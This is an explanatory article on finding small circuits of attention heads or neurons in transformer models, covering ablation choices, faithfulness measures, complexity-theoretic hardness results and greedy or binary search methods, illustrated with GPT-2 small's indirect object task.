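# Finding small sets of neurons or attention heads that explain a model behaviour: search under a size limit, gradient-based masks, and what the results show

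## Components, ablation and the size limit

Circuit discovery is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its methods search a network for a small set of parts that accounts for one behaviour, such as supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. Researchers call these parts and the connections between them a circuit. To test a candidate circuit, they disable every part outside it and check how closely the network's behaviour matches the original. The whole network always passes this test because nothing is disabled, so the search needs a limit on size.

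The technique comes from pruning, in which engineers delete weights or neurons from a trained network to make it smaller and faster. Michel, Levy and Neubig pruned attention heads in 2019. Interpretability researchers wanted explanations rather than speed. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads behind one grammatical skill of a language model. Their model and task have since become the standard test case.

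### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a small model with 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block of 12 heads, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block of 3,072 neurons. An attention head carries information between token positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the positions so far and outputs a transformed mixture of their information, using those weights. An MLP neuron works on one position at a time. It computes a number from the current state at that position and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to its block's output. In total, the model has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons.

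All these parts communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every block reads the stream and adds its own output to it. If $h_i$ is the stream before block $i$ and $f_i$ is the function that the block computes, then the block outputs $y_i = f_i(h_i)$ and the stream becomes $h_{i+1} = h_i + y_i$. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the recurrence out in full:

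$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big)$$

Here $y_0$ is the embedding of the input text. The input to any block is a sum with one term for each earlier block, and an attention block's term splits into one term per head. A researcher can replace a single term and leave the rest unchanged. A component is any unit the researcher chooses to keep or remove whole: a head, a neuron, an MLP block, or an edge (the connection from one of these to another).

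### The indirect object task

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored GPT-2 small by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 means the model gives the correct name about 35 times the probability of the other, since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$.

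In circuit discovery, a behaviour is a set of prompts and a number measured on them, so changing either gives a different behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small prefers the correct name to the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that its accuracy on the task is 79.7 per cent. The two figures can both be right, because the higher one records only whether the correct name scores above the other name, and a third word may score above both.

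The 26 heads fall into seven classes, and the main ones work in three steps. Duplicate Token Heads detect that John has occurred twice. S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) direct the attention of later heads away from him, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues searched only among attention heads and left every MLP running. When they disabled all the MLPs after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit of 26 heads relies on MLPs that were not part of the search. The circuit's relative size also depends on the unit counted. It contains 18 per cent of the model's 144 heads, but Wang and colleagues count each head at each token position separately, which makes the circuit 1.1 per cent of the model.

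### Masks and ablation

A mask records which components stay. It has one entry $m_i$ per component, 1 for keep and 0 for remove. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, write the effect on the activations $z$ (the outputs of the components) as

$$z_i \;\leftarrow\; m_i\, z_i(x) + (1 - m_i)\, \tilde z_i$$

where $z_i(x)$ is what the component computes on prompt $x$ and $\tilde z_i$ is an uninformative stand-in. Putting the stand-in in place is ablation. The components that stay then compute their own outputs from the altered stream, so their activations may differ from those in the intact model.

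Zero ablation, the simplest of several choices for the stand-in, sets $\tilde z_i = 0$. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. They suggest this is because later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset, which zero ablation removes along with the rest of the output.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts, which keeps only the information that is constant across the set. Wang and colleagues kept their templates but filled them with three unrelated names ("John and Mary went to the shop; Paul gave a drink to"). The averaged activation still carries the information that a name should come next, but not which name, or that one name appeared twice. Every original prompt repeats a name, so an average over those prompts would have preserved the duplication and given away part of the answer.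 They averaged within each template separately because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

Other-prompt ablation takes the replacement value from a single run of the model on a different prompt. It is also called resample ablation, interchange ablation or activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows on the indirect object task that the second prompt determines what the ablation removes. If the second prompt keeps the opening clause but has Mary do the giving, the ablation removes the information about who receives the drink and that name's position, and little else. If it replaces all the names, the ablation disturbs every component that handles them. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer this method to zero and mean ablation, partly because the inserted values tend to keep the model closer to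 its normal range of operation. Some earlier work instead made the second run by adding random noise to the first prompt's embeddings, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as little used now.

There is no agreed standard for scoring circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two alike. They also showed that the same circuit's score depends on the procedure used. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) had already reported that variations in method could change the interpretation.

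### Nodes, edges and weights

A mask can sit on three kinds of object. A node mask has one entry per head or neuron, and when an entry is 0 every later component reads the stand-in. An edge mask has one entry $m_{ji}$ for each pair of an earlier component $j$ and a later component $i$, so that $i$ reads

$$m_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - m_{ji})\, \tilde y_j$$

from $j$ while other readers may still receive the true $y_j$. This makes distinctions that a node mask cannot. Suppose head A influences the output only by way of head B, or alternatively influences it directly while B amplifies the signal. Ablating A as a node does damage in both cases. Ablating the edge from A to the output does damage only where a direct connection exists.

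Edges are more precise than nodes, but their number grows with the square of the number of nodes. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges in the language model CodeLlama-13B. Complete paths from input to output are a still finer unit, but Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes them impractical.

A weight mask multiplies the network's parameters, and the activations change as a result. This is the original pruning operation, and engineers often train the weights along with the mask when pruning. A removed weight is zero on every prompt, so there is no need to choose between replacing an activation with its mean and replacing it with its value from another prompt. For circuit discovery, Mondorf and colleagues froze the weights and applied the mask to the activations instead, so their result comes from intervening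 on the existing model.

### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely the masked model matches the original on the chosen behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing average logit differences. Their circuit's average was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so they credit it with 87 per cent of the full model's performance.

That percentage takes no account of what the model would score with everything ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts this floor. With $F(C)$ for the average score of circuit $C$, $F(M)$ for the full model and $F(\emptyset)$ for the fully ablated one, faithfulness is

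$$\frac{F(C) - F(\emptyset)}{F(M) - F(\emptyset)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. If full ablation had left a logit difference of 1.0 in the example above, 87 per cent would become 82 per cent. The ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a circuit that leaves out the heads that work against the right answer can score above 1.

Both measures use only the two names, whereas a divergence compares the whole output distribution. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums $p \log (p/q)$ over all possible next tokens, where $p$ is a token's probability in the full model and $q$ its probability in the masked one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) computes it at the last position of the prompt. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it is positive even for a circuit that still ranks Mary well above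 John but shifts probability to some unrelated word.

### The problem in two forms

Write $L(m)$ for the loss of faithfulness under mask $m$, averaged over the prompts, and let $N$ be the number of components. The budget form of the problem is

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} L(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i \le k$$

The user chooses $k$, the maximum number of components in the circuit, and then finds out how faithful a circuit of that size can be. Bhaskar and colleagues express the limit as a minimum fraction $c$ of components to remove. With $c = 0.8$ and 144 heads, at most 28 heads remain.

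The penalty form, which Mondorf and colleagues use, replaces the limit with a charge:

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} L(m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

Here the user picks $\lambda$, the penalty for keeping one component, and the search determines the size of the circuit. At a solution, removing any single component raises the loss by at least $\lambda$. The penalty is in units of the loss, so the same value has a different effect with a logit difference than with a divergence. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) also weights its faithfulness terms by $1 - \lambda$, so its values of $\lambda$ can't be compared with those of the plain form. In both forms, the user also chooses the prompts, the measure, the ablation and the type of component before the search begins.

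A mask with $s$ components that solves the penalty form also solves the budget form for $k = s$, because any mask of that size or smaller with a lower loss would also have a lower total of loss and penalty. The converse does not always hold. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 1 with no components, 0.6 with one and 0 with two. Keeping one component gives a lower total than keeping none only if $\lambda$ is below 0.4, and a lower total than keeping two only if $\lambda$ is above 0.6. No value of $\lambda$ meets both conditions, so the penalty form never yields a one-component circuit, although the budget form does when $k = 1$.

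### Sufficient sets and necessary components

A pass-or-fail test is sometimes more useful than a score. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a test that a circuit passes if, for instance, its divergence from the full model stays below a threshold. A set of components is sufficient if it passes when everything else is ablated. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, state the size limit in similar pass-or-fail terms. Given a network, an input and a number $u$, the task is to return a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that reproduces the network's output on that input, or report that none exists. They call this the local version of the problem, as opposed to the global version, in which the circuit must match the network on every possible input. Experiments on language models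 are closer to the local version because they use a finite list of prompts. A sufficient set can be minimal in several senses.

A component is necessary if it belongs to every sufficient set. Ablating a necessary component alone must break the behaviour, because the remaining components don't form a sufficient set. But a component whose ablation breaks the behaviour is only guaranteed to be necessary if adding components to a sufficient set never makes it fail. Otherwise, some smaller set might be sufficient without the component even though the rest of the full model is not. This assumption may not hold in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Adding those heads to a circuit can lower its score.

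*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses "necessary" in another sense, calling a whole circuit necessary if the model fails when only the components outside it are running. A circuit can be necessary in this sense even if none of its components is necessary on its own.

### An OR pair and an AND pair

Two toy models show the difference. Each has two components, with mask entries $a$ and $b$, and an output of 1 means the behaviour is intact. The OR model outputs $a + b - ab$, and the AND model outputs $ab$.

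| Components kept | OR pair | AND pair |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| the first only | 1 | 0 |
| the second only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Call a set of components sufficient if the output is 1 when only that set is kept. The OR pair has three sufficient sets (either component alone, or both). Neither component is necessary, because the other is enough to produce the output. The pair as a whole is necessary in the looser sense that ablating both destroys the behaviour. The AND pair has one sufficient set, which contains both components, and both are necessary.

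A size limit and a size penalty treat the OR and AND pairs differently. Take the loss to be 1 minus the output. With a limit of one component, keeping either member of the OR pair gives a loss of 0, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Keeping either member of the AND pair leaves the loss at 1. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per component instead, the search keeps exactly one component of the OR pair for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It keeps both components of the AND pair when $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and neither when $\lambda$ is above 0.5, because keeping only one adds $\lambda$ to the objective without reducing the loss.

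Heimersheim and Nanda point out that testing components one at a time also gives opposite answers depending on the starting model. Ablating components one at a time from the intact model reveals both members of an AND pair but neither member of an OR pair, while restoring them one at a time to the fully ablated model reveals only the OR pair.

Real models contain approximate OR and AND gates. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such backups as OR gates, but note that they usually compensate only partially. One study they cite found that backups made up about 70 per cent of the lost effect. An AND gate appears where one head depends on the output of another, as the Name Mover Heads depend on the S-Inhibition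 Heads to direct their attention away from John.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looked for AND and OR gates in indirect object circuits extracted by ACDC, an automated greedy search. The AND gates almost always combined inputs from heads with different functions, while the OR gates typically joined functions in nearby layers. A third type, the ADDER gate, was also needed. It often combined early-layer functions with later ones and tended to involve the outputs of MLP blocks, which the analysis behind the original 26-head circuit had not examined.

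## Why checking every subset is infeasible

The most direct way to find the best circuit of a given size is to test every set of that size. This is practical for very small sets. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and a computer that tests 1,000 sets a second would test all the triples in about eight minutes. But there are about $7.7 \times 10^{14}$ sets of ten heads, which would take the same computer about 24,000 years. A computer a million times faster could test the sets of ten in nine days, but it would need about 900 billion years for the $3 \times 10^{28}$ sets of 26 heads, the size of the indirect object circuit.

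Checking every subset becomes infeasible at smaller subset sizes for neurons than for attention heads. GPT-2 small has about 679 million pairs of MLP neurons. At 1,000 tests a second, testing every pair would take about eight days, and testing every triple would take about 265 years. That rate is optimistic, because each test runs the masked model on the whole list of prompts.

### Testing components one at a time

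Ablating each head on its own takes only 144 tests, but it misses both heads in an OR pair, since either one is enough to produce the behaviour. Restoring heads one at a time to the fully ablated model finds the OR pair but misses an AND pair, since the behaviour needs both of its heads.

Running both procedures can still miss components that matter. Suppose a behaviour works if components $a$ and $b$ are both present, or if $c$ and $d$ are both present, so that the output is $ab + cd - abcd$. Ablating any one of the four from the intact model changes nothing, because the other pair still works. Restoring any one to the ablated model also changes nothing, because it has no effect without the other member of its pair. All four therefore look irrelevant in every single-component test, even though the behaviour depends entirely on them. Testing pairs would reveal them, but groups of three would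 require tests of triples, and the researcher doesn't know the group size in advance.

### Large searches and hard problems

A problem can be easy to solve even when it has a huge number of candidate solutions. Adolfi and colleagues give the example of the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Twenty towns can be connected in about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways without a redundant link. You can always find the cheapest way by going through the 190 possible links from cheapest to most expensive and building each one unless it would close a loop. If circuits had similar structure, a short procedure might find the best one by checking only a tiny fraction of the subsets.

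Complexity theory studies which problems allow such shortcuts. In this field, a method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. Testing all subsets is slow in this sense because each additional component doubles the number of subsets to test.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. This conjecture is called P ≠ NP, and the hardness results below depend on it or on similar conjectures.

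The class $\Sigma_2^p$ (read "sigma-two-p") contains problems that appear to be even harder. A typical one is to decide whether at least one candidate passes a test in every one of an enormous number of cases. Finding such a candidate is difficult, and so is checking it, because a single failure rules it out.

Some NP-hard problems become manageable when one parameter, such as the size of the set being sought, is small. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) explains this using problems about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). One of its examples is vertex cover, which asks for at most $k$ vertices that touch every edge. An algorithm can take any untouched edge and try each of its two ends in turn, since one of them must be in the set. After $k$ choices there are at most $2^k$ branches,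 so the total time is about $2^k$ times the size of the graph. For $k = 10$ the multiplier is 1,024, however large the graph is. Problems of this kind are called fixed-parameter tractable because the fast-growing part of the running time depends only on $k$.

Clique is the problem of finding $k$ vertices that are all joined to one another. It is also NP-complete, but researchers believe it has no fixed-parameter method. Clique is W[1]-hard, which is evidence against a fixed-parameter method, just as NP-hardness is evidence against a fast method in general.

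A fast method might still get close to the best answer. For example, it might guarantee a circuit with at most five more neurons than the smallest possible one, or at most 10 per cent more. A problem is inapproximable under a given type of guarantee if no fast method can provide that type of guarantee.

### Results for multi-layer perceptrons

Adolfi and colleagues applied these ideas to circuit discovery in multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of layers of neurons. They define a circuit as a subset of neurons, zero-ablate all the others, and use networks whose final output is 0 or 1. They studied each problem in a local version, which covers one input, and a global version, which covers every input.

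| Question about the network | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Does a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons exist? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can ablating at most $u$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most $k$ neurons produce another input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
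| Do at most $k$ neurons overlap with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the local version of the main problem, the circuit has to match the network on only one input, so checking a proposed circuit takes one run of the network. This puts the problem in NP, which means it can be translated efficiently into a standard logic problem that has good exact solvers. In the global version, the circuit must match the network on every possible input, which number about a billion for a network with 30 binary inputs. The global version has no such efficient translation unless widely held conjectures are false.

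#P is the counting counterpart of NP: it covers questions about how many solutions a problem has, as opposed to whether it has any. Adolfi and colleagues included counting because the number of circuits would indicate how likely a rough search is to stumble on one. Computing that number turns out to be intractable too.

Two related problems are no easier than finding a sufficient circuit. The ablation problem is to find a small set of neurons whose removal breaks the behaviour, and the patching problem is to find which neurons must receive activations from another input to reproduce that input's output. Many researchers avoid zero ablation, but inserting activations from another run doesn't remove the difficulty. Finding neurons to clamp at a chosen value so that the output changes is also NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer.

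The last row of the table uses a looser definition of necessity than the earlier one. Adolfi and colleagues call a set a necessary circuit if it shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so the OR pair as a whole is a necessary circuit. Checking this property appears difficult in itself, because it depends on every sufficient circuit in the network.

One of these problems is to determine whether the output stays the same when any $k$ neurons within a chosen region are ablated. This is manageable if the region is small, which is a realistic restriction. The running time grows exponentially only with the size of the region, so a researcher could check a region of 20 neurons in a large network with about a million tests, which would take 17 minutes at 1,000 a second.

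### How a graph problem becomes a circuit problem

The proof for sufficient circuits shows where the difficulty comes from. Adolfi and colleagues take any clique problem and build a network whose small circuits correspond to cliques. The network has four layers:

- a single input neuron, which is on;
- one neuron for each vertex of the graph, which the input neuron turns on;
- one neuron for each edge, which is on only if the neurons for both its ends are on;
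- an output neuron, which gives 1 only if at least $k(k-1)/2$ edge neurons are on.

The number $k(k-1)/2$ is the number of pairs among $k$ vertices. If the graph has fewer edges than this, it can't contain a clique of size $k$. Otherwise, the full network outputs 1, and any sufficient circuit must do the same. The size limit is

$$u = \frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2.$$

A sufficient circuit needs the input neuron, the output neuron and at least $k(k-1)/2$ edge neurons, which leaves room for at most $k$ vertex neurons. But $k$ vertices can have $k(k-1)/2$ edges among them only if every pair is joined. A sufficient circuit within the limit therefore exists exactly when the graph contains a clique of size $k$. Because finding cliques is NP-hard, a polynomial-time method for finding these circuits could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

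In a small example, the graph has vertices A to E and edges AB, AC, BC, CD and DE, and $k = 3$. The network has 12 neurons, and a circuit can keep at most 8. The circuit that keeps vertices A, B and C and the three edges among them has exactly 8 neurons and outputs 1. Keeping edges AC, CD and DE also gives an output of 1, but these edges touch four vertices, so the circuit needs 9 neurons, one over the limit.

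Each edge neuron is an AND gate, and the output neuron activates when any large enough set of them is active, so it resembles an OR gate over many alternatives. The value of keeping a vertex neuron therefore depends on which others the circuit keeps. In a large graph, scoring each neuron separately can't determine which ones belong together.

The same construction shows that the problem stays hard for shallow networks, because it turns every clique problem, however large, into a network with four layers, one input, one output and connection weights of 0 or 1. The problem also stays hard for small circuits, because the size limit depends only on $k$ and clique is W[1]-hard in $k$. Adolfi and colleagues found that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the total number of neurons, or depth and width together, but their method for those cases still tests every subset.

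Adolfi and colleagues report that no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic method. These results leave open some looser guarantees, such as a circuit at most twice the minimum size. Their proof on percentages uses networks built from vertex cover problems. If every vertex has an edge, the whole network is less than twice the size of its smallest sufficient circuit, so it already meets the looser guarantee, and these networks can't be used to prove that guarantee impossible. For ablation, patching and necessary circuits, the results rule out guarantees of any constant factor.

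### The earlier results on input features

Barceló and colleagues had shown that a similar problem about a model's inputs, finding a smallest sufficient reason, is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for multi-layer perceptrons. A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values fix the model's decision whatever values the other features take. The corresponding circuit problem for one input is only NP-complete because ablation replaces each removed neuron with a single stand-in value, so there is no need to check every combination of values the removed neurons could take. Adolfi and colleagues later showed that finding small sufficient reasons is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

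Finding a sufficient reason of $k$ features doesn't require checking every subset when the model is a single perceptron, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. Barceló and colleagues prove that it is enough to rank the features by how strongly each supports the decision on the given input, then check whether the top $k$ are a sufficient reason. If they aren't, no other set of $k$ features is.

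For example, suppose three features all have the value 1, with weights of 5, 3 and 1, and the constant is −4. Fixing the first feature guarantees a total of at least $5 - 4 = 1$, so that feature alone is a sufficient reason. The other two form a larger sufficient reason, with a minimum total of $3 + 1 - 4 = 0$. Ranking works because each feature adds the same amount whatever values the others have. If the components of a language model contributed to a behaviour in this way, scoring each one once and keeping the top $k$ would give an exact answer. Hidden layers remove this guarantee because one neuron's effect can depend on another's.

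Barceló and colleagues found that all their hardness results for multi-layer perceptrons hold even with a small, fixed number of layers. But a finer analysis showed that depth can affect how hard it is to determine whether changing at most $k$ features can change the decision. For a restricted type of perceptron, this is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6, assuming that a hierarchy of complexity classes resembling standard ones doesn't collapse. Explaining a shallow network may therefore be easier than explaining a deep one, but still intractable.

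### From the theorems to trained models

The counts at the start of this section rule out exhaustive search in GPT-2 small. Concluding that no clever method could find the smallest circuit in a trained language model requires several further premises, and the theorems support some of them better than others.

The weakest premise in this argument is that trained networks are as difficult as the worst case. NP-hardness means that no method is both fast and correct on every network, assuming P ≠ NP. The networks in the proofs are built to encode graph problems, and training might never produce anything like them. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work, and call for analysis of what makes a model difficult to interpret in practice.

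Adolfi and colleagues reply that worst-case analysis is appropriate while so little is known about the networks researchers study, because it shows what is possible without extra assumptions. They also argue that experiments are consistent with this analysis, since existing methods often return unfaithful circuits, disagree with one another, and perform very differently across tasks. ACDC, which removes components greedily, runs in polynomial time, so they consider it unlikely to solve the hard problems. They attribute its successes to the easier problem of finding a quasi-minimal circuit, in which at least one known component is indispensable.

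These observations are only weak evidence that the search is hard. Miller and colleagues found that the same circuit gets different scores under different ablation procedures, so two methods could disagree even if the search were easy. A poor result from one fast method also doesn't show that every fast method would fail. A better test would measure how far each method's circuit is from the true minimum in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively.

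One of the probabilistic results rules out fast methods that fail on only a small number of problems of each size, which seems to go beyond the worst case. But it may not rule out a fast method that works on all trained networks and fails on most others, because the failures are counted across all possible networks, and trained networks could be a tiny fraction of these.

The argument also assumes that results about perceptrons apply to transformers, which Adolfi and colleagues claim only in part. Transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons, so the results are relevant to searches among neurons in their MLP blocks, but not to searches among attention heads. The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with network size, so they can't show that searching any particular model with 144 heads is hard. For that model, the evidence against exhaustive search is the number of subsets.

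The theorems also require a circuit to reproduce the network's output exactly, whereas experimenters usually accept a small loss of faithfulness. The requirement still allows some deviation, because the output in the proofs is a yes-or-no decision and the circuit can change the total that determines it without changing the decision. A graded score doesn't make the exact optimum easier to find. In the clique network, finding the $k$ vertex neurons that turn on the most edge neurons is also NP-hard, because the answer would be enough to tell whether a clique of size $k$ exists.

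It is not known whether the problem becomes easier when a circuit only has to match the network's output approximately. Adolfi and colleagues suggest studying this version. They point out that moving from whole numbers to continuous ones makes some problems much easier but makes no difference to others. For example, linear programming, which optimises a weighted sum under linear constraints, has fast methods, but it becomes NP-hard when every variable must be 0 or 1.

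They list several other possible ways around the problem. Researchers could look for a property of trained networks that stays small in practice and accounts for the difficulty, or ask for a less demanding kind of circuit that still supports useful predictions. They could also search over larger units that correspond to steps of an algorithm, or compare architectures to see which are easier to analyse. Exact solvers could be used for the NP-complete versions, and Hadad and colleagues pursue circuits with provable guarantees.

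Trained networks might also have structure that makes the search easier. If a network is highly redundant, many circuits are sufficient and a rough search is more likely to find one. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against structure that makes the general problem easy, and they note that redundancy creates another difficulty because each sufficient circuit is a competing explanation. Still, many uses of circuits don't require the smallest one. If the smallest circuit has 26 heads, a faithful circuit of 30 may be just as useful, and the theorems give little information about how often a fast method will find such a circuit.

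### When greedy search has a guarantee

Some hard selection problems do come with a good guarantee for greedy search, which starts with nothing and repeatedly adds whichever component improves the score most. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns. Let $f(S)$ be the score when the model keeps the set $S$, with $f(\emptyset) = 0$. The function is submodular if, for every set $S$ contained in a larger set $T$ and every component $i$ outside $T$,

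$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T).$$

A score $f$ is submodular if adding a component to a set never raises the score by more than adding it to a smaller part of that set would. If adding a component also never lowers $f$, then choosing $k$ components greedily achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible score for $k$ components.

To prove this, let $f^*$ be the best score for $k$ components, and let $S$ be the current greedy set, with score $f(S)$. Adding every member of the best set to $S$ would raise the score to at least $f^*$. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each member separately must sum to at least the remaining gap, $f^* - f(S)$, so at least one member closes at least $1/k$ of the gap. The greedy step does at least as well. After $k$ steps, the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k f^*$, which is less than $f^*/e$.

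An OR pair has diminishing returns. The second component adds 1 if the first is absent and nothing if it is present. An AND pair has the opposite property, because each component adds nothing until the other is there. Suppose $a$ and $b$ form an AND pair worth 1, while $c$ and $d$ each add 0.1 on their own, so that

$$f = ab + 0.1c + 0.1d.$$

With a limit of two components, greedy search picks $c$ and then $d$, for a score of 0.2, while the best choice is $a$ and $b$, for a score of 1. If $c$ and $d$ each contributed less than 0.1, the greedy score would be lower still, and it can be made arbitrarily close to 0. Greedy search therefore can't guarantee a fixed percentage of the best score for all such functions. Weaker guarantees exist for functions that are only approximately submodular, but they depend on the ratio of the components' separate gains to their joint gain. For an AND pair that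 ratio is 0, which makes the guaranteed score 0 as well.

Removing components from the full model avoids this failure, since removing $a$ or $b$ lowers the score by 1 and removing $c$ or $d$ lowers it by only 0.1. But it can fail on other combinations. Suppose $x$ alone produces a behaviour, and so do $y$ and $z$ together. Removing $x$ first doesn't lower the score, but a search that does so can no longer find the circuit made of $x$ alone.

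GPT-2 small appears to violate both conditions of the theorem on the indirect object task. The Name Mover Heads depend on the S-Inhibition Heads, so keeping both can raise the score by more than the sum of the gains from keeping each alone. Keeping a head that works against the correct name can lower the score. Greedy search may still find a good circuit in this model, but the 63 per cent guarantee doesn't apply.

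## Kinds of minimal set, and the discrete searches that reach them

A search that deletes components one at a time from a full model stops when no further deletion is acceptable. The circuit that remains may still be much larger than the smallest one that works, so "minimal" can describe several different results. Hadad and colleagues define four. All of them assume a fixed pass-or-fail test of sufficiency, which the full network passes and the empty circuit fails. A circuit that passes the test is

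- *quasi-minimal* if it has at least one component whose deletion makes it fail;
- *locally minimal* if the deletion of any single component makes it fail;
- *subset-minimal* if every smaller circuit inside it fails;
- *minimum*, or cardinally minimal, if no passing circuit in the network has fewer components.

Every minimum circuit is subset-minimal, every subset-minimal circuit is locally minimal, and every locally minimal circuit is quasi-minimal, but the reverse does not hold. A locally minimal circuit may contain two components that a search could delete together but not separately. A subset-minimal circuit has no components that a search could delete, alone or together, but a smaller circuit may exist elsewhere in the network.

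### A six-node example

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six nodes. The output combines the nodes by XOR (exclusive or, written $\oplus$), which gives 1 if an odd number of the nodes are 1 and 0 otherwise. The nodes compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

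Two equal signals cancel under XOR, so node $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$. The full network therefore outputs $x_2$. A circuit passes the test if it also outputs $x_2$ on all four possible inputs when the deleted nodes contribute 0.

Of the 64 subsets of nodes, 16 pass. Some keep $v_1$ along with both or neither of $v_2$ and $v_3$, and both or neither of $v_4$ and $v_5$. The others leave out $v_1$ and keep exactly one node from each of those pairs, which works because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. Node $v_6$ makes no difference in either case.

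| Definition | Circuits that meet it | Largest example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | 16 | all six nodes |
| locally minimal | 8 | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| subset-minimal | 5 | $v_2, v_4$ |
| minimum | 1 | $v_1$ |

The eight locally minimal circuits are the ones without $v_6$, since deleting any other node leaves a signal uncancelled. The circuit of $v_1$ to $v_5$ is one of them, although Hadad and colleagues give it as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. The full network is a better example of that, because a search can delete $v_6$ from it.

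### How many tests each kind takes

Binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in few tests. It puts the components in a list and looks for a point where the remaining components still pass the test after everything up to that point is deleted, but fail if one more is deleted. Such a point must exist because deleting nothing passes and deleting everything fails. Each test halves the part of the list that could contain it, so a network with 144 heads needs at most 8 tests. Adolfi and colleagues, who introduced the method, call the component whose deletion causes the failure a breaking point.

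A quasi-minimal circuit can be as large as the full network. If the list for the six-node network runs from $v_1$ to $v_6$, both of the search's tests fail, so it returns all six nodes and identifies only $v_1$ as a breaking point. If the list runs from $v_6$ down to $v_1$, the search deletes $v_6$, $v_5$ and $v_4$ together but can't also delete $v_3$, so it returns $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$.

A greedy pass goes through the list once and deletes each component if the circuit still meets the criterion without it. This takes one test per component, or 144 for the heads of GPT-2 small. To guarantee a locally minimal circuit, the search has to repeat the pass until a pass deletes nothing. If every pass removed only one head, that could take $144 + 143 + \dots + 1 = 10{,}440$ tests.

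In the six-node network, greedy deletion always stops at the five nodes $v_1$ to $v_5$, regardless of the order or number of passes, although the minimum set has only one node. To get from five nodes to one, the search would have to delete $v_2$ and $v_3$ together, or $v_4$ and $v_5$ together, but it only tries deleting one node at a time.

### Monotone tests

One greedy pass of deletions is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The search keeps a component only if the circuit fails without it. Later steps only delete components, so any subset of the final circuit that lacks a kept component is also a subset of a circuit that failed. Under a monotone test, every subset of a failing circuit also fails, so removing any components from the final circuit makes it fail.

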